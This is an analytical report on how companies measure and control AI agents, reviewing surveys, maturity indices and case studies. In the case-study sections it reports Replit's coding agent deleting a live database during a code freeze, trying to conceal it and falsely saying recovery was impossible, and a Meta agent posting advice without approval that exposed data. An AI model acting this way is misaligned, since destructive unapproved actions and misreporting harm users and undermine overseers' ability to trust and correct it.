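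Better definitions would only partly fix these comparisons, because companies can report only the incidents they notice. A retailer that keeps no traces can truthfully report no known incidents, while one that reviews 300 refunds a week will find some errors. If a company's incident rate rises after it improves its monitoring, that may be a good sign, because it may be catching incidents it used to miss. In EMA's survey, just over a third of respondents knew of no out-of-scope actions, but it is unclear how many had agents that stayed within scope and how many failed to notice when they didn't. Seven organisations most often learned of such actions first from a customer or partner.

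### Apparent trends

Companies seem to have become less willing to let agents change live systems without a person's approval. VentureBeat asked whether automated tests alone were enough to authorise some of these changes. In August 2026, 56% of respondents at organisations with agents said they already allowed this or were building systems to allow it within a year, down from 75% in July. The share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

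In August, the 56% was made up of 32% of companies that already allowed unreviewed changes for some low-risk agents or changes and 24% that were working towards it. The combined figure could fall if enough companies dropped their plans, even if none withdrew a permission.

The share could also have fallen because different people answered. VentureBeat surveyed a separate, self-selected group each month, and the August group had only 140 people, about 118 of them at organisations with agents. Final decision-makers on AI purchases made up 44% of the July group and 53% of the August group. Plumb found that this difference didn't explain the drop, because the share fell further among decision-makers alone, from 88% to 61%.

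The groups probably differed in other ways, though. Use of OpenAI's own testing tools rose from 31% to 59% between the same two surveys. Companies rarely adopt a tool that fast, so a change in who answered probably explains at least part of that rise, and may also explain part of the fall in trust.

June's results make the trend even less clear. Okoone's *Enterprise AI faces an evaluation gap* reports that 66% of 157 respondents allowed unreviewed changes or were building towards them. If that is a share of everyone who answered, the comparable figure for August is 47%, because 16% of the August group had no autonomous agents, and the July figure is unknown. Either way, people were moving towards unreviewed changes without much trust in them. Only one in twenty of the June respondents fully trusted automated tests, according to Machine Learning Times, which republished the results.

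Kiteworks concludes, on weaker evidence, that the gap in controls widened. Its *Data Security and Compliance Risk Forecast Report* (2025) surveyed 225 security and risk leaders in late 2025. Of these, 40% had a kill switch and 37% used purpose binding. In the larger survey a few months later, the figures were 30% or 21% for kill switches and 26% for purpose binding.

The two surveys are much more likely to have reached different kinds of organisation than to have recorded a real fall. A real fall would mean that at least a quarter of the companies with a kill switch got rid of it in about six months. The earlier survey covered eight regions, and Australia had the best results. Half or more of the later sample came from Europe and the UK, about a third from North America, and most of the rest from the Middle East and Africa. Chance alone is a poor explanation, since two random samples of these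 sizes from the same population would differ by ten points only about 1% of the time.

The questions also changed. In the earlier survey, 33% lacked "evidence-quality" audit trails, and in the later one 67% lacked "tamper-evident" ones. An ordinary log with restricted access might count as evidence-quality but would not count as tamper-evident, so the figures don't establish that the problem doubled, although Kiteworks puts them side by side as if it had.

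### Who pays and who answers

Many of the sponsors sell the control that their survey finds missing. Cequence, which sells protection for AI agents, sponsored an EMA survey that found few companies check what agents are authorised to do. Rubrik supported a study of 804 executives about the risks of agents, and the study's announcement, carried by AAP, also promotes a Rubrik product for monitoring agents and undoing their mistakes.

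A sponsor can influence a survey by choosing which controls to ask about, how strictly to define them and which answers to publicise. The Cloud Security Alliance is unusually open about its sponsor's role. It says that Strata, which sells identity management for people and agents, paid for a survey on identity controls for agents and helped write the questionnaire. The alliance's own analysts interpreted the 285 responses, which protects the analysis from Strata's influence but not the choice of questions.

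Kiteworks' report gives two different figures for kill switches and two for audits. Its summary uses the less alarming kill-switch figure (30%) and the more alarming audit figure (27%), while its conclusion uses the other figure in each case. These errors don't consistently favour the sponsor's products, so they look more like carelessness than a plan. Kiteworks discloses that it used AI to analyse the data and help write the report, and warns that AI can introduce errors.

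The sponsor's interest is easier to see in the advice, where Kiteworks recommends moving exchanges of sensitive data onto fewer platforms and sells a platform that unifies them. The report contradicts itself on whether the organisations with the best maturity scores use fewer or more such platforms than those with the worst.

Survey respondents may not know much about their companies' controls. Kiteworks found that 49% of its respondents, most of whom work in IT, security or compliance, could not name their organisation's log-management platform without asking a colleague. Their answers about less familiar matters, such as whether the company can trace an AI output to its source, therefore probably include a lot of guesswork.

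Opinions also vary with a person's job. In Grant Thornton's survey, 54% of chief operating officers worried about regulatory and compliance uncertainty over agents, compared with 20% of chief information and technology officers. An average across all executives therefore depends partly on how many of each the researchers recruited. The 950 respondents included 390 from operations and 234 from IT. The sample also included 100 leaders of private equity funds and 50 bankers, a mix that does not represent the economy as a whole.

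Large samples do not solve these problems. If EMA's 202 respondents were a random sample, its figure of 34.2% for authorisation checks would be accurate to within about 6.5 percentage points. That margin covers only sampling error, not errors from respondents who guess. Cequence also says that some of the organisations were only evaluating agents, so their answers may partly describe plans. ISACA's sample of 3,400 reduces sampling error much further, but several respondents may work for the same company, so a large employer could be counted many times.

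These figures cover few small companies. Kiteworks and EMA surveyed mostly or only organisations with at least 1,000 employees, and Vanson Bourne left out companies with revenue of $500 million or less. A shop with twenty employees can now rent an AI agent to handle refunds as easily as a large retailer can, but it is less likely to have someone on duty at night to stop the agent.

Even a well-informed respondent can describe only the agents the company knows about, so the retailer's answers would leave out the marketing department's agent.

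## Can maturity be scored, and does a higher score mean better control?

A maturity score rates how complete and established an organisation's controls are. It combines many answers into one number so a board can compare its company's score with those of others or with its own score from the year before. It is doubtful whether a higher score means better control. In one survey, companies with higher scores report fewer AI incidents, and in another, companies with the most mature safeguards have shut down agents more often than the rest.

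### How answers become a level

A maturity model gives points for answers about a list of practices, adds them into a score, and uses cut-offs to divide the scores into levels. The Data Security Maturity Score from Kiteworks uses 11 yes-or-no controls. If the retailer has five of them, it scores 5 ÷ 11 × 100 = 45, which is in the "Developing" tier. With six, it scores 55 and moves up to "Established". One of the 11 controls is a standing item on AI data governance at board meetings, so the retailer could go from five controls to six by adding that item to the board's agenda.

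McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) rates companies from level one to four in five dimensions: strategy, risk management, data and technology, governance, and controls on agents. The consulting firm surveyed about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026. Their average score was 2.3, up from 2.0 a year earlier. In strategy, governance and agent controls, only about 30% reached level three or higher.

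The rise of 0.3 is hard to interpret. McKinsey added the dimension on agents this year, and it is one of the dimensions in which companies lag. If the new average includes it, the improvement on the old dimensions was probably larger than 0.3. But if different kinds of company answered each year, the real improvement could be smaller.

An average can hide the weakness that matters most. Suppose the retailer is at level four in every dimension except agent controls, where it is at level one. Its average is 3.4, far above the survey average, but it may have no way to stop the refund agent.

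### How many companies are mature

In a Deloitte survey of 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries, only 21% said they had a mature model for governing AI agents. Deloitte's examples of mature governance are clear limits on what an agent may decide alone, real-time monitoring, and audit trails that record the full chain of an agent's actions. These criteria are sensible, but the 21% figure is based on the respondents' own judgment.

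Schellman, a firm that audits and certifies companies' AI programmes, surveyed 525 US professionals. Schellman (2026) announced the results under the headline that 74% of enterprises say they are audit-ready for AI and "only 27% actually are". The survey did not audit anyone, so both figures are self-reported. According to Schellman's *Enterprise Reality* (2026), the 27% is the share of respondents who call their own programme fully mature. A company can pass an audit with a programme it considers unfinished, so the two answers don't conflict.

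Two other companies that sell AI services use much stricter standards. Credo AI's *The State of AI Governance* (2026) finds that 4% of enterprises have governance mature enough to keep up with their use of AI, and Infosys' *Responsible AI (RAI) is not just desirable, but essential* finds that 2% meet its best-practice standards.

| Survey | What counts as mature | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Infosys | Meets the survey's best-practice standards | 2% |
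| Credo AI | Governance keeps up with the use of AI | 4% |
| Kiteworks | At least 14 of 19 AI governance capabilities | 9% |
| Deloitte | Respondent reports a mature model for governing agents | 21% |
| Schellman | Respondent calls the programme fully mature | 27% |
| McKinsey | Level three or four in agent controls | About 30% |

Much of this range probably comes from the surveys using different thresholds. None of the figures can be taken as the share of companies that control their agents well.

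### One index taken apart

Kiteworks describes its method in enough detail for a reader to check it. It scores organisations on the 11 security controls and, in its AI Governance Maturity Score, on 19 yes-or-no capabilities. The 459 organisations it surveyed have an average of 4.3 controls, for a security score of 39 out of 100, and 6.7 capabilities, for an AI governance score of 35. Kiteworks multiplies the two scores and divides by 100 to get a readiness index.

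Multiplying the scores makes sense because strength in one area then can't fully make up for weakness in the other. A company that scores 70 on security and 20 on AI governance gets 14, while one that scores 40 and 45 gets 18.

The report prints three different averages for this index. Its opening letter multiplies the two means, 39 × 0.35, and gets about 14. Elsewhere the average is 16.2, and in other places it is 18. An example with two companies explains why the first two differ:

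| | Security | AI governance | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Company B | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| Average | 40 | 35 | 17 |

Multiplying the average scores gives 40 × 0.35 = 14, but the companies' individual readiness scores average 17. The average of the products is higher than the product of the averages whenever companies that score high on one index also tend to score high on the other. Kiteworks correctly explains the 16.2 this way, and 16.2 is the right figure for the average company.

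Kiteworks doesn't explain the 18. The most likely source is a different version of the calculation. One chart gives the average readiness for each of the four security tiers, and weighting those averages by the number of organisations in each tier gives 17.6, although the same chart gives the overall mean as 16. The report also says that 11% of organisations score at least 55 on security and 50 on AI governance, and later that 19% score at least 50 on both. The security score is based on 11 controls, so it can't fall between 46 and 54. Both descriptions therefore cover the same organisations, and the two percentages should match.

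### What the points reward

Five items appear in both lists almost word for word:

- a kill switch
- sending AI access logs to a central monitoring platform
- software that stops sensitive data from reaching AI tools
- contractual controls on AI vendors
- the standing board agenda item

The overlap makes the two scores rise together, which accounts for part of the link between security and AI governance that Kiteworks presents as a finding. It also gives the five shared items extra weight in the readiness index. For a company with average scores that lacks these items, adding a kill switch raises readiness by 5.7 points, from 13.7 to 19.4, and adding the board agenda item has the same effect. Adding purpose binding, which is only in the AI governance list, raises it by 2.1 points.

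Equal weights cause a similar problem within each list. Two retailers could each have seven of the 19 capabilities, about the survey average. One might have a kill switch, network isolation, a single point for revoking access, purpose binding, human review of high-risk access, minimal data access and a rollback process. The other might have a board agenda item, a dedicated owner, written responsibilities, vendor contracts, outside validation of its compliance, traceable outputs and a quick audit record. Both would score 37, but only the first could stop its refund agent on a Friday night. Multiplying the two indices prevents a company from offsetting weak AI governance with strong security, but within each index a policy document can still offset a missing kill switch.

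The argument for equal weights is that they are simple and any other weights would be someone's opinion. This is a fair reason to publish the list and let companies see which items they lack, but a weaker reason to rank companies by their total score.

Kiteworks also uses the index to support the doubtful advice that AI governance gives more improvement per dollar than security. It calculates that raising AI governance from 35 to 60 adds about 10 points of readiness, while raising security from 39 to 55 adds fewer than 6. But 25 points of AI governance corresponds to almost five capabilities, and 16 points of security to fewer than two controls (Kiteworks says four). Each security control therefore adds about 3.2 points of readiness, more than the 2.1 or so that each AI capability adds. Neither comparison includes costs, so neither shows which gives more improvement per dollar.

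The average of 35 also includes the 36% of organisations that had not deployed AI. If none of them had any of the 19 capabilities, the average for those with AI would be about 54, but the true figure is probably between 35 and 54.

Kiteworks argues that its scores are more reliable than companies' ratings of their own maturity, because a control either exists or does not. Wishful thinking is less likely to affect the answer to a specific question than the answer to "are you mature?", but the data are still self-reported, often by people who don't know the systems well.

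### Do companies with higher scores have fewer failures?

In the Kiteworks survey, 91% of organisations in the lowest security tier had an AI incident in the past year, compared with 34% in the highest. The highest tier has only 32 organisations, about 11 of which had an incident, but a gap this wide is very unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The explanation is less clear. Kiteworks writes that organisations in the lowest tier document fewer incidents because they are less able to see them, but its figures show the opposite. It is also uncertain whether the 91% is a share of all organisations in the tier or only of those with AI. One person at each organisation described both its controls and its incidents, so a respondent who wanted to present the company well could claim more controls and admit fewer incidents.

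McKinsey's results don't show a link between higher maturity and fewer incidents. Average maturity rose, but the share of organisations reporting an AI incident stayed at about 8%. Higher maturity may have had little effect, or better controls may have kept pace with wider use of AI. McKinsey adds that confidence in companies' responses has declined, since almost 60% of those with an incident rated the response as satisfactory or worse. But that figure is based on only about 40 organisations (8% of 500), and it includes "satisfactory" ratings, which aren't clearly negative. Infosys, by contrast, reports incidents at 95% of companies over two years, so the choice of outcome measure can affect the results more than any difference in maturity.

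### Why mature companies might roll back more agents

The result that least supports maturity scores comes from Sinch, which sells communications infrastructure to businesses. It surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers at companies that use AI agents to communicate with customers or plan to. Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) reports that 74% of those with agents in production had been forced by a governance failure to roll back or shut down an agent. The figure was 81% among companies that described their guardrails as fully mature.

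The 74% is a share of companies with live agents, not of everyone surveyed. Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) reports that 62% of those surveyed, or about 1,570 companies, had live agents, so about 1,160 had rolled one back. The seven-point gap is small and could easily be chance if fewer than about 120 companies called their guardrails fully mature.

If the gap is real, one explanation is better detection, since companies roll back an agent only for failures they notice. Sinch mostly favours this explanation. Respondents' knowledge does affect their answers, as 77% of technical leaders reported a rollback, compared with 69% of business leaders. But technology companies, which presumably monitor their systems at least as well as others do, had the lowest rollback rate of any industry, at 66%.

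Mature companies may also be readier to reverse a deployment. A rollback is a corrective control, and a company can report one only if it has a working way to stop the agent. This survey counts rollbacks as failures, so it would count a retailer that shuts off its refund agent at the first faked photo but not a competitor that lets its agent pay out all weekend. About 16% of companies gave a lack of auditability as the reason for a rollback. Such an agent may have treated every customer correctly, and only a company that takes audit trails seriously would withdraw it for that reason.

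A third possibility is that mature companies run more agents. If every agent has a 36% chance of a rollback, a company with three agents has a 74% chance of at least one (1 − 0.64³), and a company with four has an 83% chance. That one extra agent produces a larger gap than Sinch found. If guardrails halved the risk for each agent to 18%, a company with eight agents would still have an 80% chance of at least one rollback.

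Other surveys link maturity with wider use. In Schellman's *2026 State of AI Governance* (2026), 78% of organisations with mature governance have agents in production, compared with 22% of those whose governance is still developing. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) found early adoption of agents at 46% of organisations with comprehensive AI policies, 25% of those with partial guidelines and 12% of those still writing them. But these figures measure whether a company has agents, and Sinch's comparison excludes companies without any. Sinch's data on financial services are more relevant. Each step up in guardrail maturity doubled a company's likelihood of being at the most advanced level of deployment.

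The order of events could also explain the gap. Sinch asked whether a company had ever rolled back an agent, but it asked how mature the company's guardrails are now. A retailer that rolled back an agent last year because it leaked customer data, and then rebuilt its safeguards, would count toward the 81% even though its old safeguards had failed.

Finally, mature governance may fail to prevent faults. Sinch's *Investing in trust isn't enough* (2026) takes this view, stating that the most governed programmes "fail even more". In its press release, Sinch (2026) quotes its product chief, Daniel Morris, who first argues that if governance were the fix, the most mature teams would roll back less, and later that higher rollback rates reflect better monitoring and "not weaker performance". The second argument undermines the first, because a rollback rate that depends on monitoring can't show whether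 governance works.

Wider deployment and greater readiness to roll agents back seem the most plausible explanations, because they don't require assuming that companies are unaware of their own failures. The survey can't rule out the other explanations because it counts companies that have ever had a rollback. A fair comparison would need the number of faults per agent over the same period.

### Maturity and profit

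Companies that invest $25 million or more in responsible AI have higher maturity scores in McKinsey's survey, and more of them credit AI with raising operating profit by over 5%. McKinsey concludes that such investment is a key enabler of lasting value, but the finding is only a correlation. A company has to be large to spend $25 million this way, and one that already profits from AI has more money for governing it. Organisations with a clear owner for responsible AI average 2.6, against 1.8 for those without one. This is also only a correlation, and if the governance questions cover ownership, part of the gap comes from how the score is calculated.

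Kiteworks found almost no relationship between spending and maturity. Organisations that put at least a quarter of their IT budget into cybersecurity averaged 39.7 on its security score, compared with 39.2 for all organisations. This doesn't contradict the other survey, which measured dollars spent on responsible AI, while Kiteworks measured the share of the budget spent on security in general.

Sinch reports that satisfaction with communications infrastructure, which it sells, is the best predictor of success with AI agents. The correlation is 0.52, the strongest among 4,656 pairs of survey answers and too large to be due to chance in a sample of this size. But Sinch measures success by confidence, and respondents who are generally positive will rate both their infrastructure and their agents highly. Confidence is also a poor measure of success in Sinch's own data, where 75% of the confident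 companies had rolled back an agent, almost the same as the average.

### What a score based on tests would measure

A yes-or-no index gives a point for having a control, whereas a score based on tests would measure how well the control works in practice. In its index, Kiteworks awards the point for a deployed kill switch whether or not it has been tested, but its checklist for reaching the third tier includes a kill switch that the company has tested within the past 12 months.

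For the refund agent, a tested score might look like this, with invented results:

| Control | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approval above $200 | Submit 60 unapproved refunds by every route to the payment system | 57 blocked, 3 paid through the marketing department's key |
| Kill switch | Four unannounced drills at night | Payments stopped after 2, 3, 3 and 41 minutes |
| Audit record | An outsider picks 25 large refunds and asks who approved each | 22 answered within a day |
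| Inventory | Match a month of refunds to the listed agents | 96% matched |

The retailer could claim all four controls in a survey and get full marks. The tests show where each control fails and roughly how often, but averaging the results would lose that information. If a drill counts as passed when payments stop within five minutes, the four pass rates average 88.5%. A reader who saw only that average would not know that one night nobody stopped the agent for 41 minutes. It would be better to publish the separate results, or at least the worst one.

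Someone other than the retailer should choose the tests, because a company that designs its own can leave out the marketing department's key. Test results go out of date when the agent changes, as with any periodic test. They also describe the controls, not the agent's decisions, so the retailer still needs to measure its rate of wrong refunds.

Companies would still be hard to compare even with tested scores, because a three-minute stop is quick for the refund agent but slow for an agent that acts many times a second. A score meant for comparison should therefore measure what an agent can still do before it stops, rather than how long stopping it takes.

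## What do case studies of real deployments show?

Case studies can show how a company's controls worked together, or failed to, whereas maturity scores rate each control separately. In the published cases, companies control AI agents mainly by giving them little freedom. Several of the controls that failed were checks that measured the wrong thing or rules that existed only as instructions to the agent.

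### Trading capability for control

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 teams that run AI agents and a survey of people who build them, both conducted between April and November 2025. Of the 306 survey responses, 86 concerned agents in production or a pilot. In 68% of these deployments the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and in 47% it takes fewer than five.

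Of the 20 interviewed teams, 16 fix the order of the work in advance. One team's agent prepares insurance approvals for clinicians. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent works out how to do each step but does not choose the steps. Only one team lets its agent explore freely, and that agent works in a sandbox, an environment cut off from live systems.

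Teams also restrict what an agent can touch:

| Restriction | Teams | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | 6 | The agent diagnoses a server fault and proposes a repair, and an engineer carries it out |
| Sandbox | 3 | The agent changes a copy of the code, and software tests the result before it goes live |
| Intermediate layer | 1 | The agent can use only simplified tools that hide the live system |
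| The user's own permissions | 1 | The agent can open only what the employee using it could open |

The team that uses the last restriction told the researchers that its agent can get around it when tools and documents have conflicting permissions.

Each restriction reduces the work the agent can do. A read-only refund agent would draft each refund and leave an employee to issue it. At two minutes each, checking all 960 refunds a day would take 32 hours of staff time. Checking only the 48 above $200 would take under two hours. Many of the teams in the study can accept the slower arrangement because speed matters little to them. Response times of minutes or longer are acceptable in two thirds of the surveyed deployments, and interviewees said that an agent that takes five minutes is still more than ten times faster than a colleague.

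The teams seem to have chosen these limits to make their agents reliable, not to satisfy an auditor. Technical performance was the biggest challenge for 38% of respondents, while 3% named transparency and governance. Only 29 people answered, so the 3% is one person. A limit chosen for reliability may work well without leaving a record of who approved what.

Limiting the number of steps an agent can take also does not limit the harm it can do. The refund agent needs only five steps to pay out on a faked photo, so it would fall within the ten-step group.

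### Checking by people, and who was asked

Only 31 people answered the question about evaluation methods in Pan and colleagues' survey. About 23 of them (74%) use human evaluation, and about half use a second model as a grader. Pan and colleagues write that 74% of deployments depend primarily on human evaluation, but people could choose several methods, so the answers don't show which one they rely on most.

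Every interviewed team with a model grader combines it with human review. The insurance team, for example, sends experts the cases where the grader has low confidence. It also sends them a random sample of the rest to catch mistakes the grader was confident about.

The insurance team is the study's closest equivalent to a hospital monitoring programme. Its hardest problem is determining whether an approval request was correct, since it learns of an error only when money is lost or a patient's treatment is delayed. Pan and colleagues describe how the team checks its agent but give no error rate, so a hospital that copied the method would not know how well it works.

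The sample is also unusual, because the researchers found interviewees through their professional networks and at technical events, and advertised the survey at a Berkeley summit, at a meetup, in an online course and on social media. They say their results describe leading practice and do not estimate how common each practice is. The survey and interview samples clearly contain different kinds of team, because 61% of the surveyed deployments use a ready-made framework for building agents, compared with 3 of the 20 interviewed teams. The question about steps had 60 responses, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

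A more serious limitation is that the study looked for successful deployments. A company that put few restrictions on its agent, lost money and withdrew it would not appear among the 86. Without failed deployments for comparison, the study cannot show whether tight restrictions kept these agents in use or whether failed agents were restricted just as tightly.

### Longer runs and fewer approvals

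People seem to give AI agents more freedom as they gain experience with them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined use of its coding agent, Claude Code, from late 2025 to early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeds 40%. Between October and January, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, although the median stayed at about 45 seconds.

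Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still supervise the agent but in a different way. That is plausible, but more interruptions could also mean that more mistakes start when nobody approves the steps first. Most interruptions are not emergency stops. The most common reason was to supply missing information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

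The heaviest users may have been unusual from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent would have been less likely to use it that often.

Anthropic also had its Claude model classify almost a million tool calls made by its business customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 74% in the earlier study, which is a share of 31 survey answers rather than of tool calls. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%), partly because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Anthropic can't see what its customers do with a result, so it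 may have missed some human checks.

These figures come from one provider, and about half the tool calls were for software engineering, so they do not show that the typical company's agent now runs for more than ten steps. In August, after these figures were collected, Claude Code's default on individual and team plans became review by a second model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts the general move away from approving every action, which it treats as impossible once agents carry out long chains of actions, but it recommends relaxing approval only for agents that have demonstrated their reliability.

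### How developers supervise coding agents

If people no longer approve each step, they have to supervise in some other way. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The researchers work at Microsoft, as did 12 of the developers.

Developers did much of their supervision before the agent started work. They listed commands it must never run, wrote standing instructions, agreed on a plan with it and broke the work into small tasks. Afterwards they reviewed the result. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, probably because the small tasks finished quickly. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One developer found that correcting an agent midway seldom worked, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

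Reviewing the code was the hardest part, because the agents produced so much of it and the developers had not written it themselves. Some developers still read every line when the code had to fit into a larger system, but many took shortcuts. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed the output for anything odd, or trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One developer released a feature written in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

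Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That is fair to the developers, but it doesn't make the evidence any stronger. Suppose an agent writes the retailer's refund check, misreads the $200 limit as $250, and also writes the test. The test submits a $300 refund and passes because the check blocks it, but a $240 refund would still go out without approval. One developer gave the same task to two different agents and trusted matching answers more, which would help here only if the second agent did not misread the limit in the same way.

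All 17 participants used agents heavily and most had generous resources, so they may supervise agents better than most people do. They also delegated fairly small tasks, so the study offers little guidance on supervising an agent that works alone for an hour.

### A healthcare platform written by agents

People who can't program can't review code by reading it. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a platform that coding agents wrote for a healthcare practice to support note-taking, scheduling and payroll. An operator without formal software training directed the agents. The researchers interviewed the operator twice and examined six months of project records.

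The operator kept control of the steps with lasting consequences. The coding agents had no access to live data. One agent wrote each change, a separate agent reviewed it without seeing the first one's conversation, and the operator tested it in a private copy of the platform. Nothing went live without her approval. This worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved as intended, but the worst failures involved things she couldn't see, such as whether a backup was usable or an audit had finished.

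| What the check reported | What was true | A refund agent's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| The backup steps took place | Nobody had established that a usable backup existed | A stop order was sent, but nobody checked whether payments ceased |
| The audit raised no failure | The audit had stopped running | The nightly comparison finds nothing because it never starts |
| Most checks passed | Checks that returned no result were left out of the total | Four missing checks disappear from the report |
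| A job had failed | The job was legitimate and simply took a long time | A slow refund is mistaken for a failed one and sent again |

Leaving out checks that didn't run can greatly inflate the reported pass rate. Suppose the retailer has 20 checks, four don't run, and 15 of the remaining 16 pass. The pass rate is 94% of the checks that returned a result, but only 75% of all 20. The four missing checks may also be the most important ones.

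The last failure in the table did the most damage. The monitor could start repairs by itself, and it disrupted the practice's operations by repeatedly trying to fix work that was not broken. Like the engineers at Knight Capital, it changed a running system on the basis of a wrong diagnosis. When a monitor can act as well as raise alerts, a false alarm may cause the outage the monitor was meant to prevent, instead of only wasting someone's time. A sensible compromise is to allow one automatic repair attempt and then call a person.

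The operator deliberately recreated a failure to see whether the test caught it. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. The retailer could similarly switch off its nightly comparison one evening and see whether anyone gets an alert.

Ferris and Bonilla also compared the platform's checks with four outside lists of security requirements and found a check for 69 of 84 items. Like a maturity score, this count shows which checks exist but not whether they work. The reviewing agents used the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same kinds of errors.

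A case study of one platform and one operator cannot show how common such failures are, or whether this way of working led to fewer faults than another would have. But the case makes it seem less unusual that Oswal and Cadeddu's idle component reported itself ready for fifty days while verifying nothing.

### Which cases become public

Interview studies overrepresent companies that are willing to talk, and news reports overrepresent failures. If an employee stops an AI refund agent after two bad refunds, no newspaper will report it. Published cases therefore can't provide a failure rate, but they can show where a control failed. Three incidents have enough public detail for us to examine what people could see, what they could stop, and what anyone could prove afterwards.

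### Replit's unenforced freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. On about the ninth day, according to SaaStr, the agent deleted a live database with records on 1,206 executives and almost as many companies. Lemkin wrote in a post reproduced by The Stack that this happened during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change.

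Lemkin could read everything the agent wrote to him, but some of it was wrong. SaaStr says the agent tried to conceal the deletion and then claimed that recovery was impossible. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data by hand. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that still existed.

The freeze was only an instruction to Replit's agent, so it could not block the agent's actions. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026), a study of the instructions people give to coding agents, points out that some of these agents' checkpoints exist only as instructions. Replit's agent also had direct access to the live database while it was developing the application, so no safeguard could block a bad command before it reached the data.

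Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced an automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Tom's Hardware, he said the separation would prevent such deletions "categorically". Replit's documentation now describes the two kinds of database as running on different companies' infrastructure. Separating the databases is a much stronger control than a freeze, because an agent that can't reach the live database can't delete it, even if it misinterprets its instructions.

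The deletion is not in doubt, because Masad confirmed it against Replit's own interest. The cause is harder to prove. Many reports repeated the agent's statement that it had "panicked instead of thinking", but a model produces such an explanation afterwards, in answer to a question, so it can't replace a trace of the commands and the results that came before them.

### Advice that exposed data at Meta

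In March 2026 an engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which saw an internal incident report. A second employee followed the advice. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that employees could then access systems holding sensitive company and user data without authorisation for nearly two hours.

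A kill switch for the agent would have been useless once the answer was on the forum. An employee made the harmful change using their own access, so controls on the agent's permissions did not apply. Holding the post for approval would have helped only if the engineer had recognised the advice as bad. A more dependable safeguard is the old practice of requiring a second person's approval for any change that opens sensitive data to more people, whether a person or an AI suggested it.

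This depends on The Information's account being right. ComplexDiscovery instead says that the agent's post itself opened access to the data, in which case approval before posting might have prevented the whole incident. ComplexDiscovery also notes that Meta has not published a detailed account. The Information's version is more credible because it rests on internal documents and Meta confirmed the incident.

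The incident would also be hard to classify in a survey. A person read the agent's output and decided to act on it, so a company could truthfully say a human was in the loop.

Meta detected the exposure and gave it the second-highest severity rating. It said that no user data was mishandled and that there was no evidence anyone had exploited the access. How much the second statement means depends on how complete the logs are. If the systems recorded every file that anyone opened, Meta could list who looked at what during those two hours. If they did not, finding no evidence would mean very little. Nobody outside Meta can tell which is the case.

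### Waymo's freeway pause

The third case involves driverless cars rather than an agent built on a language model, but it shows how a company stops a whole fleet while regulators watch. Waymo's cars had a known problem with roadworks. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes an earlier recall, after cars drove past signs marking the ramps as closed.

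On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". By 17 November, Waymo had also stopped freeway rides outside California. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that freeways had been open to Waymo's cars in five of the company's 13 areas.

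People outside Waymo could see these failures, whereas hardly any company's internal agent works in view of so many people. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* mentions a widely shared video of a car trying to pass a police vehicle that was holding back traffic.

Waymo stopped freeway driving across its whole fleet but kept its other rides running. Extending the pause beyond California went further than the regulator's order, which made sense because a fault in shared software is unlikely to be limited to one state. The response was slow compared with a kill switch, since up to 12 days passed between the Route 101 incident and the national pause. Safety problems had already forced Waymo to halt freeway rides in California once before in 2026, so whatever evidence justified the first restart was not enough.

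Waymo then filed two recalls with the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other concerning cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, says the recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report that puts the number at 3,871. The same article says Waymo had reportedly installed the update for police signals but was still developing the one for closed lanes. Waymo said that nobody had reported a collision or injury involving the closed lanes. This is consistent with the state's finding of an imminent hazard, because that finding concerns future risk.

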